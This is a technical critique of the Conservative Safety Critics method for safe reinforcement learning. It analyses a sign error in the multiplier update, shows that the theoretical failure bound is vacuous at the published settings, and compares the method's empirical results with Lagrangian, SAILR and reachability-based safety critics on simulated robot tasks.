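The multiplier should rise when the predicted failure rate exceeds χ. Bharadhwaj and colleagues define the violation as

violation = previous failure rate + average Â_C / (1 − γ) − χ

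and print the update, both in the main text and as equation 59 in the appendix, as

λ ← λ − η · violation,

where η is a learning rate of 0.04. This has the wrong sign. Their objective contains the term −λ × violation, and the program is supposed to minimise it over λ. The slope of that term with respect to λ is −violation. Gradient descent subtracts the slope, so the correct update is

λ ← λ + η · violation.

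For example, if the robot failed in 10% of its episodes and the average Â_C is 0, the violation is 0.07. The multiplier λ should rise by 0.0028, but the printed rule lowers it by the same amount. If the program prevents λ from going below 0, the penalty eventually disappears for a robot that keeps falling. If it doesn't, λ becomes negative and the policy update starts to favour risky actions. The standard rule in Stooke and colleagues raises λ in proportion to the violation, and SQRL's update also raises it when the estimated risk is above the threshold.

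The error may be only in the paper and not in the code. But the paper's convergence theorem for reward relies on the claim that λ strictly decreases during training, which would not generally be true of a working multiplier. CSC's low failure rates don't rule out an error in the code, because the filter might have produced them even if λ had little effect.

Even with the correct sign, the conservative critic can push λ too high. Bharadhwaj and colleagues define the average Â_C to include the overestimate, Δ, and the update multiplies that average by 100. If the robot never falls and its true average cost advantage is 0, the violation is 100Δ − 0.03, so λ keeps rising whenever Δ is above 0.0003. At a Δ of 0.01, λ would rise by about 0.039 per update, nearly 14 times as fast as it would with a real failure rate of 10% and no overestimate. The upward pressure on λ eases only as the policy's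 behaviour becomes more like the behaviour recorded in the buffer.

### Three sources of caution

CSC's caution comes from the inflated critic, the action filter and the multiplier λ, and a designer could use any of them without the others. Setting α to 0 gives an ordinary critic, executing the first action drawn removes the filter, and fixing λ at 0 removes the risk penalty from the policy update.

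The filter and λ also affect each other. The program measures failures with the filter switched on. If the policy proposes a step into the hole 10% of the time and the filter always replaces it with a safe action, the measured failure rate is 0. With an accurate critic, λ then falls, and training does less to discourage the step. A low failure rate in training therefore doesn't show that the policy would be safe without its filter.

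This makes it hard to attribute a good result to the conservative critic. Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared CSC with CPO, unconstrained training, a fixed penalty of 10 for each failure, and a safety critic that uses 20 networks to estimate its uncertainty. They did not run CSC with α at 0 or without its filter. They tried α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and found nearly the same performance. Perhaps the smallest value already inflated the risk estimates enough, or perhaps the filter and the multiplier produced most of the benefit. A run with α at 0 would have helped distinguish these explanations.

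The methods that come closest to isolating one source differ as follows:

| | Inflated critic | Action filter | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | yes | yes | yes |
| SQRL | no | yes | yes |
| Conservative critic in Bethell and colleagues | yes | none described | yes |
| Ordinary critic in Bethell and colleagues | no | none described | yes |

Comparing CSC with SQRL would not isolate the effect of the inflated critic, because SQRL also has a practice phase in which failures do no harm. Bethell and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training some agents with an ordinary critic and others with a conservative one, all under the same Lagrangian constraint. But their conservative critic is not identical to CSC's, and their agents had no filter, so the experiment tests only the critic's effect through the policy update.

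## What is the claimed bound on failures, and what is it worth in numbers?

Guarantees for Lagrangian methods usually concern the end of training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues claim more for CSC: a limit on the failure probability after every policy update. By their Theorem 1, with probability at least 1 − ω, the new policy satisfies

failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1−γ) + √(2δ)γε_C/(1−γ)²

At CSC's published settings, the last term of the bound alone can reach about 2,800, and the overestimate Δ is far too small to cancel it. Since no probability exceeds 1, the theorem places no limit on the probability of failure at those settings. The proof still shows what the conservative critic would have to contribute to such a guarantee.

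### What each term means

| Term | What it measures | At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| χ | The failure limit | 0.03 |
| ζ | How far the old policy's measured failure rate may lie below its true rate | Depends on the number of episodes |
| Δ/(1−γ) | The critic's overestimate, scaled up to a whole episode | 100Δ |
| √(2δ)γε_C/(1−γ)² | The possible effect of reaching different states after the update | 1,400ε_C |

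The quantity ε_C is how much riskier or safer the new policy's choices are, on average, than the old policy's, in the state where this difference is largest.

The sampling error, ζ, arises because the program estimates the old policy's failure rate from a limited number of episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues give a bound on ζ proportional to √log(1/ω)/N, where N is the number of samples. The error of an estimated rate usually shrinks more slowly, as 1/√N, and they use that form to prove a later theorem. The 1/N form is right for a robot that never falls. Even then, 100 episodes without a fall show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3%, which is the entire failure limit. The confidence also applies to each update separately, so at ω = 0.05 about five updates in 100 could fall outside the guarantee.

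The theorem supports using a conservative critic because Δ/(1−γ) has a minus sign in the bound. The more the critic overestimates the added risk of the new policy's actions, the lower the bound.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from the action filter and ends with a statement about the next policy:

1. The filter accepts an action only if Q_C(s,a) ≤ (1−γ)(χ − measured failure rate). An action's cost advantage cannot exceed its total risk, so the estimated advantage, Â_C, obeys the same inequality. Dividing by 1−γ and rearranging gives: measured failure rate + Â_C/(1−γ) ≤ χ.
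2. If this holds for every action, it also holds on average. The proof averages over the states that the old policy visited and the actions that the new policy would choose there.
3. The old policy's true failure rate is at most ζ above the measured one, and the average Â_C is Δ above the true average advantage. Substituting the true quantities gives Lemma 1: old failure rate + (average A_C)/(1−γ) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1−γ).
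4. The left-hand side of Lemma 1 is a forecast of the new policy's failure rate. It is inexact because it uses the old policy's states, so the proof adds an allowance for the error.
5. The KL limit, δ, restricts how large that allowance can be. Adding it to the right-hand side of Lemma 1 gives Theorem 1.

The allowance comes from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the paper that introduced CPO. They begin with an exact identity: the new policy's cost minus the old policy's cost equals the average of A_C, divided by 1−γ, over the new policy's states and actions. Nobody has data from those states before the new policy runs. Achiam and colleagues therefore use the old states and prove that the resulting error is at most

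2γε_C/(1−γ)² × (average total variation distance).

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' action probabilities. If a robot with two options goes from taking one of them 50% of the time to 57%, the distance is 0.07. The factor 1/(1−γ) appears twice because the policies may choose differently at many steps, and each different choice may change the robot's states for many steps afterward. With γ = 0.99, about 100 steps matter in each case.

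Pinsker's inequality bounds this total variation distance by √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence. The program limits only the average KL divergence over states, but this is enough because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality). The average distance is therefore at most √(δ/2), or 0.071 at δ = 0.01. Since 2√(δ/2) = √(2δ), this bound gives the last term of Theorem 1.

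Achiam and colleagues had already proved that CPO keeps cost below its limit plus this same term. Theorem 1 adds ζ, which they had left out, and subtracts Δ/(1−γ), the only term through which conservatism improves the guarantee.

### The bound at CSC's own settings

Bharadhwaj and colleagues do not evaluate Theorem 1 at the settings they used, but the arithmetic is short. They can't compute ε_C before the update, so they use the limit ε_C ≤ 2. The last term is then

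√0.02 × 0.99 × 2 / 0.0001 ≈ 2,800.

To bring the bound back down to χ, 100Δ must be at least 2,800, so Δ must be at least 28. The paper gives this requirement as a formula, Δ > 2√(2δ)γ/(1−γ) + (1−γ)ζ, and proposes to meet it by choosing a large enough conservatism weight, α. It says a large α could in principle increase Δ arbitrarily.

It could not, because they also cap Q_C at 1. If risks lie between 0 and 1, an advantage lies between −1 and 1, so an estimated advantage can exceed the true one by at most 2. Even an excess of 2, which cannot be reached, would give a bound of about 2,600.

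A smaller KL limit would also reduce the last term. Setting that term equal to Δ/(1−γ) and solving for δ gives

δ = ½ · (Δ(1−γ)/(2γ))².

This value of δ is about 0.00005 at Δ = 2 and about 0.000013 at Δ = 1. The paper's setting is 0.01, which is roughly 200 and 800 times as large, respectively. With δ = 0.00005, a robot that takes a particular step 50% of the time could take it at most 50.5% of the time after one update. It would need about 92 updates to reach 90%, compared with seven at δ = 0.01.

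A more careful proof could reduce the 2,800 term. The true risk is a probability, so ε_C cannot exceed 1, which halves the term to 1,400. If the KL limit held in every state instead of on average, the new policy's choices could differ from the old policy's by at most 0.071 in any state. Then ε_C could not exceed 0.071, and the term would fall to 99.

The two factors of 1/(1−γ) are a known weakness of such bounds. Dai and Gluzman (2021) point out in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* that these bounds become useless as γ approaches 1, although the algorithms they are meant to justify work best with γ close to 1, typically 0.99 or 0.995. For problems with finitely many states, Dai and Gluzman replace one of the factors with a coefficient that reflects how long a difference in the agent's position continues to matter. If it matters for about n steps, the term for CSC drops from 2,800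 to about 28n, or to about 0.99n when combined with the other two improvements. Even if the robot's choices mattered for only one step, the last term would still be about 1, and a robot heading for a hole needs more than one step to turn round.

Achiam and colleagues note that a method that used the penalty in their bound as written might take very small steps when γ is close to 1, so they let the designer choose δ freely. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend CPO to limits on the probability of a high total cost. They also warn that the bound loosens as γ approaches 1 unless δ also shrinks, and that their bounds, like CPO's, do not account for errors in estimating the advantages.

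An algorithm can work well even if its theoretical bound is useless. In tests by Achiam and colleagues, CPO kept the average cost close to its limit, and almost exactly at it on the simpler tasks. But the theorem cannot explain these results, because any failure rate would satisfy its bound.

### From the filtered actions to the next policy

The numbers depend on Lemma 1, whose proof also has gaps. The proof requires every action to pass the filter. But when none of the 100 proposals passes, Bharadhwaj and colleagues have the robot take the one with the lowest estimated risk, even though that risk is above the threshold, so the inequality in step 1 is false for that action. The lemma therefore fails when it is most needed, after an epoch with a failure rate above χ, because the threshold is then negative.

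When the inequality does hold for all the policy's actions, it is stronger than the conclusion. The threshold is never above 0.0003. If every action the policy might take at the start of an episode had an estimated risk below that, and none of the estimates was too low, the policy would fail in at most three episodes out of 10,000. It would therefore meet the 3% limit, and no theorem would be needed to show this.

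Step 2 also moves from the actions that the robot executed, which the filter checks, to the actions that the updated policy would propose before filtering, which the lemma averages over. Suppose that, near the hole, the old policy proposed a step with an estimated risk of 0.5 in 10% of its visits, and otherwise one with a risk of 0.0001. The filter rejects the dangerous step, so every executed action passes. If the dangerous step earns more reward, the update may raise its share to 14%, which is within the KL limit. The new policy's average cost advantage in that state is then 0.02, nearly 70 times the threshold. The measured failure rate has the same flaw, because the program records it with the filter on.

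This step can be repaired. Theorem 1 is about policies that solve a constrained problem whose constraint is the averaged inequality from step 2, with the estimated advantages. An exact solution would satisfy that inequality regardless of what the filter did, but CSC enforces it only through λ. CPO's line search also checks the estimated cost constraint and shortens the step if the new policy violates it. Adding that check to CSC would better justify Lemma 1.

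Even after this repair, Δ could not be large. The constraint requires the average Â_C to be at most 0.0003. The average Â_C is the true average advantage plus Δ, so

Δ ≤ 0.0003 − (true average advantage).

If the new policy is about as risky as the old one, its true average advantage is near 0, and Δ can be at most about 0.0003. This lowers the bound by at most 0.03. A Δ close to 1 would require the old policy to be almost certain to fail in every state it visited, and the new policy to choose almost perfectly safe actions in those same states. If the critic overestimates the advantage by more than this inequality allows, the new policy violates the constraint and the lemma no longer applies. A larger overestimate therefore lowers the bound but also makes the constraint harder to satisfy, and the proof doesn't account for the second effect.

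The proof also mixes two ways of counting failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues define the failure rate without discounting, but the bound they take from CPO is for discounted cost. The difference can be large, because their episodes last up to 500 steps. At γ = 0.99, a robot that fell after 350 steps in every episode would have a discounted cost of 0.0297, just under the limit of 0.03. Setting γ to 1 would make the two counts agree, but the last term of the bound would become infinite. *ACPO* (2023) presents an algorithm for limits on long-run average cost, and derives a separate bound because the discounted one does not apply to average cost.

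### How much overestimate the training rule supplies

Bharadhwaj and colleagues cite CQL to justify a positive Δ. They equate the new policy's average advantage, which is its average Q_C minus the old policy's average Q_C, with the term that CQL bounds. But the theorem by Kumar and colleagues bounds a policy's average value, not the difference between two averages. Overestimating every action equally raises the average but cancels out of the difference. In the earlier example, the average estimate could rise by 8.9 while Δ stayed at 0.089.

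The training rule also inflates the difference, by α times the mismatch Σ(π − π_b)²/π_b for a table-based critic. Zhang, Shao and colleagues identify this mismatch as the Pearson χ² divergence (unrelated to the failure limit χ) in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

The dependence on mismatch creates a conflict with the KL limit. The last term of Theorem 1 is small only if successive policies are close, but if they are close, there is little mismatch and hence little overestimate. The conflict is visible in the condition that Bharadhwaj and colleagues derive for α. With its terms rearranged, it reads

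α > (1/(1−γ)) · max over states of [G/√n + 2√(2δ)γ + (1−γ)²ζ] / mismatch.

Here n is the number of visits to the state in the data, and G is a constant that reflects how noisy the costs and movements are. The first term in the brackets is CQL's original allowance for limited data. The other two terms make Δ large enough to cancel the effect of the policy change and the sampling error.

With enough data to ignore both kinds of noise, the condition becomes α > 28/mismatch. For two similar policies, the mismatch is about twice the KL divergence, so at the KL limit it is about 0.02, and α must exceed 1,400. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used 0.5, and the largest value they tried was 5. At α = 0.5, Δ would be about 0.01, which lowers the bound from 2,800 to 2,799. The condition must also hold in every state, but where the update left the policy unchanged, the mismatch is 0 and no α is large enough.

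Reducing δ makes the conflict worse, because the Δ that the training rule produces shrinks in proportion to δ, while the Δ that the theorem requires shrinks only in proportion to √δ. At δ = 0.00005, the theorem requires a Δ of 2, but the mismatch is about 0.0001, so α would have to be around 20,000.

A real replay buffer also contains data from much older policies, which increases the mismatch and therefore the overestimate. The condition on α doesn't cover that case, because it compares each policy only with its immediate predecessor. If the guarantee relied on stale data, it would also improve as the critic's evidence became less relevant.

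### The total number of failures

Theorem 1 limits the failure rate of one policy at a time. Theorem 3 shows that if this limit shrinks as χ_t ∝ 1/√t, where t counts the policies, the total number of failures in T steps of training grows no faster than √(|S||A|T), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible states and actions.

If the total number of failures grows like √T, failures become steadily rarer. If the limit were exactly 1/√t and the robot ran one episode per policy, the limits would add up to about 62 failures in the first 1,000 episodes and about 199 in the first 10,000. A constant limit of 3% would allow 30 and 300 failures over the same periods. The theorem implies only that the average failure rate tends to 0, and the total may keep growing without end. This is weaker than the conclusion Bharadhwaj and colleagues draw, which is that training will converge to a policy that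 incurs no failures.

The proof adds up the bound from Theorem 1 over all the episodes. The shrinking limits contribute a multiple of √T. The sampling errors contribute the factor √(|S||A|T), because the error for each combination of state and action shrinks as the robot encounters it more often. The remaining contribution from each episode is

−Δ/(1−γ) + √(2δ)γε_C/(1−γ)²,

and the proof drops it. Dropping it is legitimate only if it is zero or negative, which brings back the requirement that Δ be at least 28. Otherwise each episode can add up to about 2,800 to the bound, which then grows in proportion to the number of episodes. It is less informative than the obvious fact that a robot can fail at most once per episode.

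The factor |S||A| is a particular problem for robots. A walking robot's joint angles and motor commands vary continuously, so the number of possible combinations is infinite, and so is the stated bound. Counting only the combinations that occur in training does not help, because if none recurs, T steps contain T combinations and √(T × T) is T.

The theorem doesn't describe the published experiments either, because they kept χ fixed throughout training.

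### What Bharadhwaj and colleagues concede

Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that some failures are inevitable and that the limit of 100 draws breaks the guarantee early in training, but they maintain that it holds for most of training. They cite measured failure rates, which soon fell below the chosen limit. These rates are evidence of how the algorithm behaves, but they don't support the theorem, because no measured rate could contradict it.

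They also report failures when χ was set to 0, and offer two explanations. One is that the neural network makes errors early in training that the theory cannot account for precisely. This is plausible and applies at every value of χ. The other is that they bound the probability of failure, so the number of failures is bounded but not zero. That explains failures at χ = 0.03 but not at χ = 0, because a robot whose failure probability is 0 does not fail.

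In the abstract of one version of the paper, Bharadhwaj and colleagues write that the safety constraints "are satisfied with high probability during training". In another, they write that the constraints "are likely to be satisfied" with high probability. They don't mention in either version that the bound exceeds 1 at the settings they used.

### The case for a safety margin

The theorem's basic reasoning holds whatever its constants are. If an estimate exceeds the true failure rate by some margin and the program keeps the estimate below χ, the true rate is below χ by at least that margin. Achiam and colleagues used the same reasoning for CPO. They increased each step's cost by a learned prediction of how likely the robot was to enter an unsafe state soon, then limited this inflated cost instead of the real one. In their tests, this almost fully offset CPO's approximation errors.

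The reasoning applies most directly to the action filter, which uses an action's whole estimated risk rather than its advantage. If the critic does not underestimate an action's risk, an action that passes the filter at threshold ε has a true risk of at most ε. But the training rule guarantees an overestimate only on average over the policy's actions, and it can push the estimate for a common action below its true risk. Extending this protection to each action requires a critic that does not underestimate the risk of any of them.

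In Theorem 1, subtracting Δ/(1−γ) has exactly the same effect on the policy update as lowering the limit χ. At γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 0.0001 gives the same margin as lowering χ from 0.03 to 0.02, which any Lagrangian method can do by changing one number. Unlike a lower limit, a conservative critic can be more cautious in the places where the policy has moved away from its data. The theorem doesn't capture this difference because it averages the overestimate over all the states the robot visits. Experiments are needed to show whether this targeted caution prevents falls, ideally by comparing CSC against an ordinary critic with a stricter χ.

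## How do conservative critics compare with Lagrangian baselines in tests?

Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that CSC caused fewer failures during training than four other methods, but none of the four was a Lagrangian method with an adjustable multiplier. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) tested CSC alongside a Lagrangian method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, but they discussed the two as part of one group and gave no figure for the difference. There is therefore little direct evidence that a conservative critic beats Lagrangian training. The standard baselines have also changed in the several years since these tests.

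### Five simulated tasks

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC in simulation on two navigation tasks, two pushing tasks for a Panda robot arm, and a walking task for the Laikago, a four-legged robot.

| Task | What earns reward | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot | Reaching a goal in a maze with traps | Spending 25 steps inside traps |
| Car | The same, with harder steering | The same |
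| Panda arm, standing block | Pushing the block to a goal | The block topples |
| Panda arm, marked area | Pushing the block to a goal | The block's centre leaves the area |
| Laikago | Walking as fast as possible | The robot falls |

An episode lasted 500 steps unless a failure ended it. Each method had four training runs per task, with different random seeds.

The traps are less deadly than the hole in the earlier examples. The robot has a health counter that starts at 25 and drops by 1 for every step in a trap, and it dies when the counter reaches 0. It can spend up to 24 of its 500 steps in traps without a recorded failure. The cost signal stays at 0 until the robot dies, so the critic must learn from deaths alone which places are dangerous.

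Bharadhwaj and colleagues considered the Laikago task, the hardest of the five, so difficult that they started the agents with a policy already trained to keep the robot standing. The 0/1 failure signal was therefore not enough for this task. The researchers concede that, without this kind of help, CSC will fail on tasks that are difficult to solve, for example because the robot is unstable.

### Failures during training

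The four baselines were:

- trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an on-policy method that ignores cost and limits each policy change by KL divergence, as CSC does
- TRPO with a fixed penalty of 10 for each failure
- CPO
- "Q-ensembles", the method whose safety critic is made of 20 networks

Bharadhwaj and colleagues report that CSC had significantly fewer failures per episode than all the baselines, with comparable or better reward. They show these results as curves, and the only number they give for the difference in failures is a reduction in failure rate of "up to 50%" compared with earlier methods for safe exploration.

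"Up to" means this is the largest of several reductions. With five tasks and at least two earlier methods, there were ten or more comparisons, and the largest of ten noisy results tends to overstate the true effect. If the true reduction were the same in all ten, and each measurement had an independent standard error of 15 percentage points, the largest would overstate the truth by about 23 points on average, so a true reduction of 27% would typically be reported as "up to 50%". The paper does not give the actual errors. Four runs per method are too few to measure the size of the difference well, but they are enough to detect a large and consistent one, since if two methods were equally safe, all four runs of one would beat all four of the other only one time in 70.

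The advantage was also temporary. CPO and Q-ensembles eventually came close to zero failures too, but CSC got there much earlier. For example, if CSC failed in 10% of its first 500 episodes and CPO in 10% of its first 1,000, and neither failed again, CSC would have half as many failures (50 rather than 100), although the final policies would be equally safe. Avoiding those 50 extra failures matters for a robot that breaks when it falls. But the result shows how quickly the agent becomes safe, and a Lagrangian baseline would have been most informative here because Lagrangian methods are usually criticized for adjusting λ slowly.

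It is not entirely clear which failure limit, χ, applied. χ is given as 0.03 in the caption for the main plots, which cover four tasks, but as 0.05 in the caption for the full set of five.

### Changing the failure limit

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also ran CSC with several values of the safety limit χ. Stricter limits reduced failures in every task but slowed the growth in reward. Even at χ = 0 there were "quite a few failures" early on, and the failure rate took about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps, to fall.

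This experiment helps settle whether the code has the same sign error as the printed update for λ. According to the conference version of the paper, the action filter in practice draws 100 actions and executes the one with the lowest estimated risk, whether or not it passes the acceptance threshold, ε. If the code does this, ε has no effect on the robot's choice, and the limit χ can influence behaviour only through λ.

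With the printed sign, a stricter limit would make λ smaller and the robot less careful. The tests showed the opposite, so the code probably had the correct sign. The limit's effect on λ is also large enough to matter. With the correct sign, lowering χ from 0.03 to 0 at the same failure rate raises λ by an extra 0.0012 per update. The policy update multiplies λ by 100, so after 50 updates the weight on cost would be higher by 6.

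The result also means that CSC's low failure rates are partly due to its multiplier, an ordinary Lagrangian mechanism that the experiments never tested alone.

### Seeded data and graded costs

Two further tests used only the car. In one, Bharadhwaj and colleagues put 1,000 recorded steps, equal to two full episodes, in the replay buffer before training. They labelled each step unsafe if the car was inside a trap and safe otherwise. All the methods then failed less often, and CSC's improvement was particularly large. They attribute this to CSC's conservative training rule, which comes from a method designed for recorded data.

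At least part of the gain may come from the seeded data rather than from CSC's conservatism. TRPO and CPO learn from fresh attempts and normally discard old data, and the paper does not explain how they used the seeded steps. CSC trains its critic on the whole buffer, as any off-policy critic would. The seeded labels are also much more informative than the usual signal because they mark the traps themselves, whereas the robot would normally have to fail to produce a single label of 1. An ordinary off-policy critic might have benefited just as much.

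The other test replaced the 0/1 signal with a graded one, so the car received a penalty for every step in a trap. Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe this as strictly easier, since the critic can detect danger before the car dies. CSC again had significantly fewer failures than the baselines. One objection to the main comparison is that it put CPO at a disadvantage, because it provided only sparse failure signals and Bharadhwaj and colleagues themselves regard CPO as a method for continuous costs. The graded test partly answers this objection by showing that CSC's lead on the car did not depend on sparse signals.

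### The missing baselines

Bharadhwaj and colleagues say they left out some methods because they need extra knowledge, such as a safe default controller, the location of the unsafe states, or a function that checks whether a state is safe. That reason does not apply to Lagrangian methods, which can use the same 0/1 failure signal as CSC. CSC is itself a Lagrangian method with a different critic and a filter. The paper also lists the improved Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues among approaches that assume a continuous cost, but the multiplier's update does not require one.

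The baseline closest to a Lagrangian method with an adjustable multiplier is TRPO with a penalty of 10, which is equivalent to fixing λ at 10. Whether 10 is a heavy penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. If a robot gets 1,000 for a crossing and a detour reduces that reward by 100, losing only 10 for a fall gives it little reason to take the detour. An adjustable multiplier would keep rising until the detour gave a higher total reward after penalties.

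TRPO and CPO also lack CSC's filter. They execute the first action they draw, while CSC draws 100 and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. Some of CSC's advantage over them could therefore come from using any reasonable critic to choose among 100 actions.

Q-ensembles is the most informative baseline because it has a safety critic and shares most of CSC's settings. CSC reached low failure rates earlier than Q-ensembles, which is the best evidence in the paper that the conservative rule helps. However, the Q-ensembles critic is also cautious, in a different way, because it accounts for disagreement among 20 networks. The comparison therefore does not show what an ordinary safety critic would have achieved.

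A run with α = 0 would have shown how much the inflated risk estimates matter, but there isn't one. In the formula for a table-based critic, the shift in each estimate is 100 times as large at the highest α that Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried as at the lowest. The filter picks the action with the lowest estimate, so this should often change which action the robot takes. The results barely changed, which is weak evidence that they were mostly due to something other than the inflated estimates.

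### CSC beside a Lagrangian method

Wagener and colleagues ran CSC as a baseline for their own algorithm, SAILR, on two simulated tasks. In the first, a point robot earns reward for following a circle of radius 5 at high speed but fails if it moves more than 2.5 to the left or right of the centre. Two thirds of the circle is therefore out of bounds.

In this task, the critic has to recognise danger at least 20 steps ahead. The robot has a top speed of 2 and can slow down by at most 1 per second, so a full stop from top speed takes two seconds, or 20 steps, and a distance of 2. If the robot is heading straight for the boundary at top speed and is only 1 away, no action can stop it from crossing, and a filter with 100 proposals is no better than a filter with one.

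In the second task, a simulated two-legged runner called a half-cheetah earns reward for forward speed. It fails if one part of its body leaves a height range of 0.4 to 1.

Wagener and colleagues compared SAILR with three methods:

1. CPO.
2. A plain Lagrangian method, which they call PDO. It updates the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used on-policy algorithm, and adjusts λ in the usual way.
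3. CSC, which they built by adding a learned conservative critic to PDO and using it to filter actions.

CSC differs from PDO only in its critic and filter, so this is almost exactly the comparison the original paper lacks. However, a gap between the two could come from the filter, the inflated estimates, or both. The failure limit was 0.01 and the step size for λ was 0.05. The point robot trained for 2 million steps with 10 seeds, and the half-cheetah for 5 million with 8. The published tables of settings list neither the conservatism weight nor the acceptance threshold, so it is hard to judge how conservative this version of CSC was.

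Wagener and colleagues plot three measures for each method: the deployed policy's return, its safety, and the number of violations during training. They discuss CPO, PDO and CSC as one group. On the point robot, all three versions of SAILR did better than this group on every measure. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had "orders of magnitude fewer safety violations" than the group, and its deployed return was comparable to CPO's. Even with its filter, CSC was therefore far less safe than SAILR, and the written results don't show whether the filter made it safer than PDO.

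Wagener and colleagues also repeated the point-robot test with the original 0/1 cost for all methods. The baselines earned high returns when deployed, but violated many constraints during training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues designed CSC for this kind of signal and reported low failure rates with it. The two results are in some tension, though the tasks and policy optimisers differed, and Wagener and colleagues used their own version of CSC.

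### What SAILR had that CSC lacked

SAILR was given much more prior information than the methods it beat, so its large lead does not prove that its learning algorithm is better. It has a backup policy, which for the point robot just brakes. Before each step, SAILR compares the estimated risk of the proposed action with the risk of handing control to the backup immediately. If the action is riskier by more than a threshold, the backup takes over.

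SAILR checks added risk, whereas CSC's filter checks total risk. SAILR's thresholds ranged from 0 to 0.2, depending on the task and how it estimated risk. CSC's threshold is at most 0.0003 if χ is 0.03, or 0.0005 if χ is 0.05.

SAILR also began training with an advantage in estimating risk. One version trained its critic on 10 million examples spread evenly over the point robot's possible states and actions, five times the number of steps in the whole training run. To collect these examples, Wagener and colleagues had to place the robot in chosen states, including dangerous ones, and observe what happened under the backup policy. Other versions predicted risk with a model of the robot's movements.

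SAILR's estimates also used a graded cost, which begins to rise before the robot reaches the boundary. With a plain 0/1 cost, only the version with an accurate model of the robot was both safe during training and successful afterwards. The version with the pre-trained critic no longer did both, and neither did a version whose model had the robot's mass wrong by half. Much of SAILR's advantage over CSC therefore came from information CSC did not have.

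SAILR and CSC differ in their learning algorithms. When the backup takes over, SAILR penalizes the policy and treats the episode as finished for training, so the policy learns to stop proposing actions that the filter would reject. In CSC, a successful filter prevents bad proposals from raising the measured failure rate, so λ can fall while the policy still proposes dangerous actions.

In the half-cheetah test, one version of SAILR used a simple filter that predicted the runner's height one step ahead. This version had no violations during training, but its policy was consistently unsafe once the filter was removed. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the filter rejected every available action in some states, so the policy could not learn which alternative was acceptable. The CSC paper plots failures only during training, with the filter on, and does not report how safe the final policies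 were without it.

### Does the conservative rule produce a better critic?

An agent can fail for many reasons, so it helps to test the critic alone. Chen and colleagues did this on the two control problems where CSC's rule did worse than SQRL's ordinary Bellman rule. One is the double integrator, in which a particle must stay between −1 and 1 on a line and can accelerate or brake by at most 1. At position 0.5, moving right at speed 1, the particle needs a distance of 0.5 to stop, so it can stop just at the boundary. At speed 1.1 it needs 0.605, so it cannot stop in time. A good critic should rate the second state as riskier.

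Chen and colleagues scored the critics by AUROC, the probability that a critic ranks a randomly chosen unsafe state as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Overestimating every state's risk by the same amount does not change the score, so conservatism alone does not lower it. CSC's lower score means that its rule made the critic rank states less accurately, and CSC's filter relies only on that ranking.

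However, the comparison is flawed because the two rules used different discount factors. Chen and colleagues tuned each rule around the settings in its original paper, keeping the discount factor at 0.99 for CSC's rule but trying 0.7 and 0.9 for SQRL's and choosing 0.9. A failure 20 steps ahead counts as 0.82 at a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.12 at 0.9. The difference between the rules may therefore be partly due to discounting, since Thananjeyan and colleagues had already found that too high a discount factor blurs a safety critic's estimates. Testing an ordinary critic trained at 0.99 would have separated the effect of discounting from that of the inflation. CSC's rule did best at the smallest α tested, which still counts against the inflation because the discount factor was the same for every α.

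A third rule did far better than both, with an AUROC close to 1 on each problem. It comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory used to find the states from which a system can still avoid failure. Its critic estimates how close the system will come to the boundary, so it needs a measured distance at every step instead of a 0/1 failure signal. A car with distance sensors has this measurement, so it can learn about a wall without hitting it.

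### Other safety critics against Lagrangian methods

Several studies have compared other kinds of safety critics with Lagrangian training. They are only indirect evidence about CSC, but they show whether a critic that can intervene could plausibly help.

Chen and colleagues tested their reachability critic on two tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems with hazards. When the critic judged an action unsafe, a separate safety policy took over. Over five seeds, the method had significantly fewer violations than CPO and the Lagrangian version of PPO, but its task performance suffered. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to their strict definition of safety, which aims for no violations rather than the permitted number that the Lagrangian method targets.

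Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods, including plain Lagrangian training and SQRL. Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times as well as the next best method in six simulated tasks and three times as well on a physical robot, measured by task successes relative to violations. Like SAILR, it has a second policy and a head start, so the result is stronger evidence for intervention by a separate policy than for any particular way of training the critic.

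*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) takes an approach closer to CSC's. Its algorithm, CDMPO, combines a conservative loss with a critic that learns a range of possible outcomes instead of an average. On two Safety Gym tasks, CDMPO achieved the highest return and had fewer violations during training than the other methods. SAC-Lag achieved good rewards but often broke the constraint, as one would expect if its critic underestimates cost. But CDMPO differs from SAC-Lag in several ways, so its better results cannot be attributed to conservatism alone.

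| Test | Uses CSC's training rule | Lagrangian baseline | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadhwaj and colleagues, five tasks | Yes | None | Up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe methods |
| Wagener and colleagues, two tasks | Conservative critic, in the filter | Yes | SAILR far safer than both; no figure for CSC against the Lagrangian method |
| Chen and colleagues, known safe states | Yes, critic only | None | Worse separation of safe and unsafe states than SQRL's rule |
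| Chen and colleagues, Safety Gym | No | Yes | Fewer violations and lower performance than the Lagrangian method |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, six simulated tasks | No | Yes | 2 to 20 times the next best ratio of successes to violations |
| *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, two tasks | No, a different conservative loss | Yes | Highest return and fewer violations |

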